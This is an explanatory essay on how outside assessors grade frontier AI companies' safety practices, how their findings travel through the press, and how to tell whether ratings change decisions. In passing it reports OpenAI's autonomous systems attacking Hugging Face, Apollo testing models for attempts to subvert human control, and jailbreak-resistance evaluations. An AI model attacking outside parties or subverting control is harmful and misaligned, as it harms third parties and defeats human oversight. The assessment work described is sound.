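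Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement for much of the case.

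At OpenAI, critics are more concerned about access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

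Even full access would not produce a ranking, because the assessors are studying different things. At OpenAI, Apollo looks for signs that models try to subvert human control, while Transluce checks the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to a comparison. METR put several companies through the same repeatable exercise and assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model. The companies decided which unpublished information METR could disclose.

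Reports like these could give FLI better evidence, particularly for its indicator on independent review of safety evaluations. But if a company gives no outsiders access, FLI would still have to judge it by its public documents.

### Who the graders are

FLI campaigns on the same risks it grades companies on. Axios notes that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that panel members such as Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj share its concerns. FLI chooses the panel and says it looked for experts without conflicts of interest, but an expert with no financial tie to any company can still hold strong views about the whole industry.

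Such a panel would probably be strict with every company, which would lower the grades more than it would change their order. A reader who thinks FLI exaggerates the dangers could reasonably discount the Fs and still accept that Anthropic does more than xAI. The low grades also have some support from outside FLI's circle. John McDermid, who directs a centre for the safety of autonomous systems, said in the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024) that the first edition's low grades did not surprise him. He thought companies' frameworks relied on testing finished models instead of designing for safety, so it was hard to see how they could score well.

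FLI's views could affect the ranking through its choice of indicators. For example, a company gets credit for endorsing the 2025 statement against building superintelligence. If reviewers weight the ten information sharing indicators equally, this one can add at most about 0.07 points to the total (4.3/60). That is more than OpenAI needed to keep its C+ in July 2026, but much smaller than the 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

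The main safeguard is that FLI publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, including the companies' survey answers, so readers can judge the grades for themselves. However, they cannot tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade.

SaferAI has a more direct conflict, because its researchers scored the G42 framework it had helped write. G42 finished ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, which could have happened without any favouritism, since people who know the criteria will naturally write a framework that covers them. G42's rank is therefore weak evidence that it manages risk better than Google DeepMind does. Sceptics can check the published reasoning behind each of G42's scores, and leaving G42 out would not change any other company's score.

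Researchers who score companies may also hope to work for one later, which could bias their scores. The transparency index guards against bias by scoring every item twice and publishing each score next to the company's own words. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, gives OpenAI zero on disclosure of how it acquires training data and quotes the relevant passage from OpenAI's documents, which lists only broad sources such as public information, partners and users. Readers who think the passage deserved the point can use it to dispute the score.

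Embedded assessors have different conflicts of interest, because they need the company's permission to be there. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says it is not. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom work in the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

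METR itself had disclosed the social ties and the shared office. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not taking payment for its OpenAI pilot either. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, but that it never made payment depend on the results. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

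These measures address money, but not Gyges's point about authority. An assessor that a company can dismiss has a reason to be lenient, even if it never acts on that reason. FLI does not have this problem, since it can give a company an F without losing access.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, argues that FLI's approach penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Its customers decide how to adapt a model and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also told Axios that it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on those companies' power.

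The objection has some merit. One of FLI's indicators is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. This is much easier for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. But a company may also get credit for openness, because FLI's indicator on support for outside safety research counts access to models.

The indicator on removing safeguards explains little of Mistral's result. It belongs to the current harms domain, where a B instead of an F would have raised Mistral's total from 0.33 to at most 0.83, a D-. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which also release open-weight models, scored 0.88 and 0.87. Mistral lost most of its marks in other domains, where it could have done better without closing its models, for instance by publishing a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy or by answering the survey.

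Openness can also be a reason to expect more from a developer. Once people have downloaded a model, the company cannot take it back or repair every copy, so testing for serious dangers before release is particularly important. Mistral got an F for risk assessment too.

### Does a better grade mean less risk?

Stein-Perlman published percentages on AI Lab Watch despite his doubts about them. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers given those doubts. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute, and that more cautious alternatives would convey less. Oliver Habryka, who worked on the design, added that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts, such as the areas where companies differ most.

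Another commenter, Anders Lindström, asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered. The numbers work as a guide to the written evidence, which is how Habryka described them. But without a definition, a reader cannot tell how close a company that scores 37% is to adequate. Stein-Perlman's notes on each company are more useful for making decisions than his percentages.

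SaferAI defines its scale much more carefully, but a precise score for a framework is useful only if better frameworks make companies safer. FLI and SaferAI base their indicators on expert judgement and on practice in older industries, which is a reasonable starting point. Neither method tests whether companies with higher scores later have fewer or less serious incidents. Such a test would be hard to run because there are only about a dozen companies to compare and most of their frameworks are a few years old at most.

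SaferAI's researchers assumed that a framework is a lasting commitment, and that assumption now looks weaker. The Future of Life Institute reports that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger limits. Anthropic did so in version 3 of its framework, nine months after the version that SaferAI's researchers had scored.

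Incidents are also hard to interpret. In the same summer that FLI named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, news broke that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The grade may still be right. OpenAI may well have tested its models more thoroughly than its competitors and still had more accidents, because its models can do more and far more people use them.

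FLI holds every company to the same standard, whatever its models can do. Anthropic's Mythos model has found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and has written working attacks without human guidance. A company whose models cannot do this has much less danger to manage, even if it manages that danger badly.

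## How do the results reach executives, investors and policymakers?

The full July 2026 report from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is at least 120 pages long, and everything from page 25 onwards is supporting evidence. Executives, investors and legislative aides are more likely to see a shorter version, such as a two-page summary or a news story. Assessors also contact the companies directly, and this may reach employees who never see the publicity.

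### What FLI publishes

The full report is the best version for readers who want to know why a company got its grade, because it includes the reviewers' reasons, the method's limitations and recommendations for each company.

The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary suits readers who have only a few minutes. It has the complete table of grades, but only six of the nine key findings and none of the recommendations or limitations. It omits the finding that five companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, though with serious gaps, but keeps the finding that four of those companies had retreated from pledges to pause development. This makes the summary somewhat more negative than the report.

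The Future of Life Institute's web page has all nine findings and the recommendations, which it presents as ways for companies to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". That is a fair description of publishing a whistleblowing policy, but a strange one of the recommendation that Anthropic restore its commitment to pause.

FLI also writes press releases, and journalists reuse their wording. Cumming (2025) announced the December 2025 edition for FLI in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. He reported incremental improvements in areas such as risk assessment, but wrote that companies still fell "far short of emerging global standards". Reuters quoted the criticism and left out the improvements, at least in the version that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*. That version also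 omits the grades, so its readers could not tell from it which companies were doing worst.

### News coverage

News agencies give an assessment a much wider audience than FLI could reach alone. BNN Bloomberg (2025), a Canadian business broadcaster, and Carrier Management (2025), a trade magazine for the insurance industry, both ran the Reuters story under its original headline. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Companies Falling Short of Global Safety Standards, Study Finds* reported the results for managers. These are the best-documented routes to investors and executives outside the AI companies, although publication doesn't show that investors or executives read the stories.

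The news agency AFP covered the new edition in July 2026. In South Africa, eNCA ran its story as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, and the Paraguayan newspaper La Nación covered the results the next day in *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026). AFP swapped two of the ranks, listing DeepSeek as fifth and Z.ai as eighth. The same story had already placed DeepSeek just behind xAI, which was seventh, but a busy reader could easily miss the contradiction. An error in an agency story can spread to every outlet that prints it.

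AFP left out the retreat from pause pledges, which was the main point of the Axios story. An investor who read only the AFP story could therefore have formed a quite different idea of the July index's findings from one who read only the Axios story.

### How one finding changed on the way to the headlines

The reviewers' comments behind the finding about pause pledges are more specific than the headlines. Anthropic had once promised to pause unilaterally, but now promised only to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. One reviewer quoted in the Future of Life Institute's discussion of safety frameworks judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

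According to the comments on the other three companies, OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also backed away from its own commitments.

The table shows how the criticism spread from there to Axios and to WKNO, a public radio station in Memphis, which carried it under the headline *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

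| Version | Source of the criticism | Target of the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed discussion in the full report | One reviewer | Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral pause |
| Key findings in the full report | "Reviewers" | Four companies that weakened or voided their pledges, some citing competitors |
| Two-page summary | "Reviewers" | The same four companies, "despite calling publicly for a pause" |
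| Axios | "The panel" | The same four companies, which weakened or eliminated their commitments |
| WKNO's headline and summary | A "third-party review" | Leading AI companies that "quietly backed away from some safety protocols" |

The biggest change happened inside FLI's report, before any journalist was involved. In its key findings, FLI repeated the words of one reviewer's remark about Anthropic but presented them as the opinion of several reviewers about four companies. Other reviewers may well have agreed, since the detailed discussion also quotes criticism of OpenAI and of "all the developers", and FLI's conclusion attributes the view to the whole panel.

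For the two-page summary, FLI cut the clause about competitors and added the one about public calls for a pause. The full report's introduction attributes those calls to Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind. It doesn't mention Meta, but a reader of the summary would assume that Meta had called for a pause too.

WKNO's headline and summary of the finding left out the company names and the word "pause". They added "quietly", which describes Anthropic poorly, because the company announced the new version of its framework on its website.

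Krishan (2026) kept the most detail of any journalist in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, and interviewed Sabina Nong of FLI, who led the evidence-gathering. Nong explained how the four companies' changes differed. However, Krishan linked the "undermined safety frameworks" quotation to the companies' recent calls for a coordinated pause, which the reviewer was not criticising.

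The basic fact that all four companies weakened their commitments was reported correctly at every step, but the lost details would be useful to a lawmaker. If a company says it will pause only when its competitors do, a law that binds all of them could remove its reason not to pause, while a company that has dropped the pledge altogether may be unwilling to pause even if its competitors do.

### Direct contact with companies

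FLI e-mailed its latest survey to the companies about six weeks before it gave the reviewers their evidence. A company probably needs several departments to answer it. Its lawyers would know how it protects whistleblowers, while the staff who arrange outside testing would know whether an evaluator has financial ties to the company. These people would learn from the questions what outsiders expect of them, even if they never read a news story about the index. FLI doesn't say who fills in the survey at each company, so this route is plausible but unproven.

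It also depends on the company's cooperation. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without a response to the survey, according to eNCA. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one.

The Stanford-led transparency index involves closer contact with companies, because its researchers send them their draft scores and invite them to object. To contest a score, an employee has to find the relevant document and compare it with the indicator, which takes far more attention than reading a headline. The many changes to the 2025 draft scores are good evidence that companies engage.

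The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) recommendations can be just as specific. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing of its models relates to its own use of them, and it indicated that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. In response, FLI recommended that OpenAI evaluate risks before broad internal use begins. Someone who schedules tests at OpenAI could act on that without reading the rest of the report. Unfortunately, a competitor could also conclude that it is safer not to disclose such information.

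Some recommendations are much less tailored. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all received the same three, word for word, even though Alibaba Cloud did better than the other two on governance.

Who can act on a recommendation also varies. An in-house lawyer could draft the whistleblowing policy that FLI wants from DeepSeek. But FLI also wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group, and an employee who agrees would still have to persuade those leaders or the board. FLI addresses its recommendations to whole companies, so someone inside has to pass each one to a person who can carry it out.

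### Other reports and campaigns

Some readers learn about an assessment only through another organization's publication. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, condenses the Foundation Model Transparency Index into one of eight highlights in its chapter on responsible AI. It states that companies "grew less transparent this year", because the average score fell to 40 in 2025 after rising from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024.

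The highlight doesn't mention that the researchers rewrote most of the index for 2025 and changed which companies they scored. Companies may have become less transparent, but because of these changes the averages can't show by how much. A policymaker who reads only the highlight would have no reason to suspect this. The chapter's table of contents lists the transparency index but not FLI's index or SaferAI's ratings.

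Assessors also pass on each other's findings. FLI draws on SaferAI's evidence about safety frameworks, but its scorecard shows only one letter for each company, while SaferAI provides 65 scores and suggests improvements. An executive who wants to fix a weak framework would learn much more from SaferAI.

FLI is an advocacy group as well as an assessor. It has a newsletter with more than 70,000 subscribers, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It can promote its grades through channels that a university group lacks, but its advocacy may also make a sceptical official less willing to rely on the grades.

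Other campaigners have borrowed the format. The website *OpenAI Report Card* grades OpenAI on how well it has kept its October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who allowed it to restructure. On nonprofit control, for example, the site says OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not the intent, because nine of the 11 directors of its controlling foundation also sit on the company's board. The site covers only OpenAI, so readers can't use it to compare developers. But it grades OpenAI on obligations that the two attorneys general negotiated, so officials in those states have a clearer reason to look at it than at a general safety grade.

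### Which briefings are documented?

A private briefing could let officials or investors ask questions that a two-page summary doesn't answer, but there is little public evidence that assessors have given such briefings on their grades.

The Future of Life Institute refers to policymakers and others "who rely on the Index", but does not name them or describe how they use it. Tegmark's statement that the survey was affecting discussions inside companies also comes from the assessor, and he does not name a company or meeting.

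Some contacts are better documented, but they concern other matters or have an unknown audience:

- FLI launched the July 2026 edition in Seoul, and Nong spoke to Krishan from the launch. His article doesn't mention who attended.
- Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, warned about AI risks at a UN conference in Geneva that same week. Axios reports his warning but not that he presented the grades.
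- Robert Trager, another reviewer, regularly advises governments and industry leaders on the governance of technology, according to his biography in the report. He could easily mention the index, but the biography doesn't say that he does.
- Florida's governor directed state agencies in March 2026 to work with FLI on harm from AI companion apps. This shows that FLI has access to officials, though the project is separate from the index.

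Private briefings often leave no public record, so there may have been many more. But claims that officials or investors have been briefed on the grades deserve little weight until somebody names the audience and the date.

### How companies answered in public

Reuters asked the companies about the December 2025 edition, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". xAI replied, "Legacy media lies", in what looked like an automated response. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond immediately.

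Google DeepMind's statement could have been a reply to almost any report about AI safety. The company was more specific in July 2025, when it objected that SaferAI's ratings left out some of the company's safety work. In July 2026, Mistral said that FLI's approach did not suit open models. Specific replies like these are more useful because readers can check them against the indicators.

Public silence is a poor guide to what happens inside a company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai did not answer Reuters in time, but all four completed FLI's next survey. A reply from xAI's press address dismissed one edition, although the company had completed the survey for it. Different departments probably answer journalists and assessors, and a press office may see no advantage in drawing attention to a D grade.

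### Letters, percentages and prose

Letter grades are easy to report because most readers remember them from school. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, opens by calling the December index a report card that companies would not want to stick on the fridge. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic would probably be harder to present this way. Readers also know that an F means a company has failed, but they would need to know SaferAI's scale to judge whether 34% is acceptable.

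The July coverage also reported letter grades more accurately than the other formats. Axios, AFP and Krishan all gave Anthropic's C+ correctly, while AFP confused two ranks and Krishan misplaced a quotation. Imprecise statements about grades can still spread. Krishan repeated FLI's statement that no company exceeded a C- for existential safety, which is true, but the highest grade in that domain was a D+.

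Rankings produce news even when little has changed. FLI's July 2025 press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), led with one company overtaking another. Nong, however, told The American Bazaar that FLI saw "two clusters of companies" in the December results, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of the other five. Her description is more useful than the order within each group. In July 2026, only 0.01 points separated fifth place from sixth, but 0.69 points separated third from fourth.

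Research on college rankings suggests that readers respond to the order itself. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, found that when a college rose one place in the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, it received about 1% more applications. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, the underlying ranking had no effect on applications, even though readers still had the data on quality. The effect on investors in AI companies may be smaller, since they have more time and better advice than most college applicants. But an assessor that wants a response still has a good reason to publish a ranking, even when the differences between developers are too small to mean much.

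Prose is the most useful format for someone who has to fix a problem, because Meta's staff cannot work out what to change from a D+ alone. It is also the easiest format to distort, as the pause finding shows. Journalists can preserve careful attribution if they are given it. In July 2025, The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) attributed a criticism to one reviewer rather than the whole panel. FLI could make this easier by stating how many reviewers agreed with each comment, without naming them.

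A business choosing a supplier can use the letter grades to compare how suppliers govern themselves, as eWeek suggested. It also wants to know how the product behaves, which other rankings now cover.

### Competition from rankings of models

On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its own safety index. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse when a user tries to get around their refusals. The score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, but a model that refused everything would not come first.

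The two indexes have almost the same name but measure very different things. A company could do well on the new one without a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, since that index scores only what the company's models do. A reader who hears that a company "came top of the safety index" may not know which index is meant.

Artificial Analysis wants to help "users and decision-makers" choose models, so it competes with FLI for some readers. It has the advantage of updating its results as new models come out, while FLI publishes twice a year. It also covers 56 models, which is useful to executives because they usually have to choose a particular model. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks that accompanies its index, which may reassure corporate buyers, although both companies also develop models.

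Its first version deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, leaving out bias, manipulation and data privacy. The test conditions also differ between models. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without additional safety filters. A buyer who plans to add filters to an open-weight model could therefore get better results than the model's score suggests.

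A model ranking is probably a better starting point for that buyer. Investors and regulators have more reason to care about the company, because its next model may behave differently while the same people decide whether to release it.

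## How can anyone tell whether an assessment changed a decision?

Suppose an AI company gets a failing grade for having no public whistleblowing policy, and publishes one five months later. To find out whether the grade led to the policy, an evaluator has to estimate what the company would have done without the grade. Statisticians call this the counterfactual, and researchers have several ways of estimating it, some much better than others.

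The estimate is hard because other events in those five months could also have led the company to act. A state legislature may have passed a law protecting whistleblowers, an employee may have taken a complaint to the press, or a competitor may have published its own policy. Suppose an assessor marks down ten companies for the same gap, and six of them publish a policy within a year. If a new law would have made five of the six do so anyway, the assessor changed one decision. The public record would look the same if the law would have made all six do so and the assessor had changed no decisions.

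An assessment can also work by preventing a change. If a company was about to drop a policy but kept it for fear of a worse grade, outsiders would see no change.

Very little of the research on this question is about frontier AI. The best studies are about internet companies, face-recognition software, industrial pollution and Brazilian mayors, but their methods and the lessons from their mistakes also apply to frontier AI.

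### Counting citations and news stories

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) scores internet and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Like the AI assessments, it works from companies' published policies and discusses preliminary results with them. In *Tracing RDR's Top 5 Areas of Impact in 10 Years*, RDR lists many signs of its own success. The UN's human rights office cited it, as did a UN special rapporteur in a report on disinformation. A telecoms industry group drew on RDR's index for three of the ten performance indicators it proposed to its members.

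A citation shows that the writer knew of the index and thought it worth mentioning, but not what the report would have recommended without it. People who have already made up their minds also look for sources to cite. The industry group's indicators are better evidence than the citations because the group took something identifiable from the index. Even so, the group might have found similar indicators elsewhere, and a proposed indicator has no effect until a company acts on it.

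Organisations can know about an index and barely use it, so counting how many have heard of it can overstate its influence. In 2018, Lauren Kogen, a communication researcher at Temple University, interviewed 14 civil society groups about the Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) index. Seven knew the index and considered it highly relevant to their work, but had used its data only superficially. When Kogen asked why, many said something like "I'm not sure" and that they should probably look at it again. In RDR's *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (2022), Kogen attributed this to small, overworked staffs facing tens of thousands of data points.

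### Asking the people involved

Kogen also interviewed companies, which provides more direct evidence about their decisions. *From Statistics to Stories* (Kogen, 2024) gives the full analysis, drawing on these confidential interviews and RDR's internal records. The index ranked 22 companies at the time. Fifteen of them had discussed their preliminary results with RDR, and 11 agreed to speak to Kogen, as did one company outside the index. Eight of these 12 interviewees said they had changed their disclosures to reflect RDR's recommendations.

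This is much stronger evidence than a citation, because people in a position to know described both a change and the reason for it. But Kogen could not interview half of the ranked companies. At least seven of the eight interviewees who reported a change came from ranked companies. If they were right, the index influenced at least 32% of the companies it ranked (7/22). The share would be at least 82% (18/22) if all 11 companies that gave no interview also changed something because of the index. The true share may be closer to the lower figure, since a company that ignores a ranking has little reason to spend time discussing it.

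Rebecca MacKinnon, RDR's director at the time, gave a larger number. She told DW Akademie that 17 of the 22 companies had made changes between 2017 and 2018, many of them in direct response to the evaluation. The method had stayed the same, so the two years were comparable. However, the 17 include companies that changed for any reason, so only her "many of them" is a claim about the evaluation's influence. In those months, many companies were rewriting their privacy policies for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from May 2018.

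Interviews have other problems. The US State Department, which helped fund RDR, had required the evaluation, and Kogen was hired to do it. An interviewee might well be polite about a project in that setting, even in confidence. People can also be wrong about their own organisations. A policy manager may sincerely believe that a low score persuaded the company to make a change, without knowing that the chief lawyer had already decided to make it. Kogen concluded only that the index was having some influence on disclosures, policies and discourse, to an unclear extent.

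An evaluator can learn more from interviews by asking why a policy changed before mentioning the assessment. The interviewee's account is much stronger evidence if they bring up the assessment unprompted and a dated e-mail or draft supports the story. Interviews are also the only method that shows how an assessment had its effect. For example, one civil society group told Kogen that the index made its advice to companies, or its threats, more credible, which statistics on company behaviour could not have shown.

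### Comparing companies that were and were not audited

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii (the maker of Face++) recognised a person's gender from a photograph. All three companies' software did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to about 35%, compared with about 1% for white men. On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent each company the results with the other companies' names removed, and the following February they published them with all the names included.

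Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, as a comparison group. The table shows the share of all faces that each company's software got wrong. The 2018 figures for the first three companies are the 2017 rates minus the published reductions.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error, May 2017 | Error, August 2018 | Change in points |
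|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | −7.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | −8.3 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | −5.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.66% | Unknown |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.60% | Unknown |

The three audited companies averaged 9.40% in 2017 and 2.17% in 2018, an improvement of 7.23 points. It would be wrong to credit all of this to the audit, because face recognition was improving everywhere. The usual correction, called difference-in-differences, is to subtract the improvement in the comparison group:

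effect = improvement of audited companies − improvement of the others

The trouble is that nobody ran the test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Their average in August 2018 was 7.63%, but without a starting point there is no improvement to subtract. It is still possible to work out what different starting points would imply:

| Assumed 2017 average for Amazon and Kairos | Their improvement | Implied effect of the audit |
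|---|---|---|
| 7.63% (no change) | 0 | 7.23 points |
| 9.40% (same as the audited companies) | 1.77 | 5.46 points |
| 14.86% | 7.23 | 0 |

The audit had no effect by this measure only if Amazon and Kairos had an average error rate of almost 15% in 2017, well above that of IBM, the worst of the audited companies. That seems unlikely, though possible.

Other details suggest that the audit prompted the changes. The researchers had not shared their test photographs with any company, so none could train its software specifically to pass. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, with drops of 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In August 2018, Amazon's software still misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%.

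The nearly unchanged error rates for lighter-skinned men are only limited evidence that the assessment caused the improvements in other groups. Software that is already right 99% of the time has almost no room to improve, so any general advance in the technology would also have shown up mainly in the groups with higher error rates.

Two companies are a very small comparison group, and the researchers did not pick them at random. They chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos partly because it had engaged publicly with the first audit. Kairos had therefore been exposed to the audit's results even though it was in the comparison group. A later comparison might also have shown a smaller gap, because Amazon made what it called a "significant update" to its software in November 2018, three months after the retest, according to VentureBeat.

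A commentary in Communications of the ACM rightly notes that the study does not prove that the audit caused the improvements. But the commentary also mentions a blog post in which Microsoft described changing its training data and testing so that the software would work comparably across skin tones and genders. Together with the speed of the response and the gap in the 2018 results, this makes it more likely than not that the audit brought the improvements forward, though no one knows by how much.

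### Hundreds of companies instead of five

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied several hundred firms that received environmental ratings meant to guide investors, a large enough sample that one unusual company could not determine the result. Many of the firms got their first rating because the rating agency had expanded its coverage, not because of anything they had done. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the rating from the effect of whatever might otherwise have attracted the agency's attention.

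Chatterji and Toffel expected firms to respond most strongly to poor ratings, especially if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. They found that firms with poor initial ratings later improved more than other firms. If AI companies behave similarly, a missing whistleblowing policy would probably be among the first things they fix, since adopting one costs far less than delaying a model.

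Such a comparison can go wrong in three ways, all of which matter for AI. The simplest is that bad years tend to be followed by ordinary ones. Suppose a factory that normally releases 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year has an accident, releases 130, and gets a poor rating. The next year it releases 100 again, an apparent improvement of 23% that the rating did not cause. An AI company that gets a low grade after a scandal could recover in the same way.

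The comparison group may also get worse because of the ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of the first ratings by KLD Research & Analytics, in the early 1990s. The researchers had expected ratings to encourage improvement, but found that a favourable rating led firms to perform worse afterwards. Suppose that poorly rated firms each cut their pollution by five tonnes, while well-rated firms each add five. If the groups are equally large, total pollution is unchanged, but an evaluator who compares them will find a difference of ten tonnes per firm in favour of ratings. Anyone measuring the effect of AI grades should therefore check what happens to the top-rated company as well as whether the low-rated ones improve.

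Finally, ratings can affect companies that are not rated. *Rating Your Corporate Peers* (The Society Pages, 2015) reports that Sharkey and Bromley combined KLD's ratings of public companies with government data on toxic emissions and found that companies with more rated peers were more likely to reduce their own emissions. If rated firms cut ten tonnes because of the ratings and their unrated peers cut four for the same reason, the usual comparison between them would show an effect of only six tonnes and understate what the ratings achieved.

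### Letting chance decide who gets the information

An experiment avoids most of these problems. If researchers choose at random who receives some information, the people who get it should differ from the rest only by chance, and laws, scandals and competitors affect both groups alike.

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran an experiment with the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities at a national convention. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. Several earlier trials had shown that such letters get more people to pay on time. The other 937 mayors received no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned each municipality's mayor and tax officials to ask whether it was sending reminders. The interviewers did not know which mayors had been invited.

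Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Comparing those who came with those who stayed away would bring back the original problem, because the mayors who chose a session on tax revenue may have been keener on collecting tax. Hjort and colleagues instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and then adjusted for attendance. In simplified form:

effect of attending = effect of being invited / share who attended because of the invitation

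They estimated that attending the session raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, on top of the 32% of uninvited municipalities that already used them. An invitation alone therefore raised use by about four points (10.3 × 0.379 ≈ 3.9). The ten-point figure is right for judging how persuasive the session was, but the four-point figure is more useful to an assessor deciding whether to organise briefings, since most of the people it invites may not turn up.

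The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 20.7. The true effect could be twice the headline figure or close to nothing. Hjort and colleagues looked for signs of a false result and found none. For example, mayors who had attended were no more likely to use electronic procurement, which the session had not covered.

The experiment also followed the information through several steps. Two years later, attendance had made beliefs about the letters more accurate among tax officials as well as mayors, so somebody had passed the information on inside the town hall. The researchers could not measure the last step, which was whether people then paid more tax.

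Reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and a trusted association of municipalities offered the session together with well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues warn that costlier or more political decisions may be harder to influence. They also can't rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked just as well. A law on frontier AI is costly and political, so a briefing on safety grades would probably have an effect smaller than ten points.

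### Why frontier AI is a hard case

There are about a dozen frontier developers, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades most of the important ones on the same day, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Companies that no one assesses are mostly smaller or less advanced, so they would probably have behaved differently anyway. They can also read their competitors' grades, as the unrated polluters presumably could.

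Even a perfect experiment would have difficulty detecting an effect among so few companies. Suppose an assessor randomly chose six of 12 developers to grade, and a year later four of the graded companies had adopted a new policy, compared with one of the others (67% against 17%). If the grades had no effect, a gap at least this large in favor of the graded group would still occur by chance about one time in eight. There are 924 ways to choose six companies out of 12, and 112 of them put at least four of the five adopters in the graded group.

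AI assessors also often revise their methods, as SaferAI and the Stanford-led group both did in 2025, so a company's score can rise or fall while its behaviour stays the same. By contrast, Raji and Buolamwini could use the same photographs twice, and RDR kept its method fixed between 2017 and 2018. AI assessors could make scores comparable across years by leaving a core of indicators unchanged, or by scoring each company under both the old and the new rules in the year of the change.

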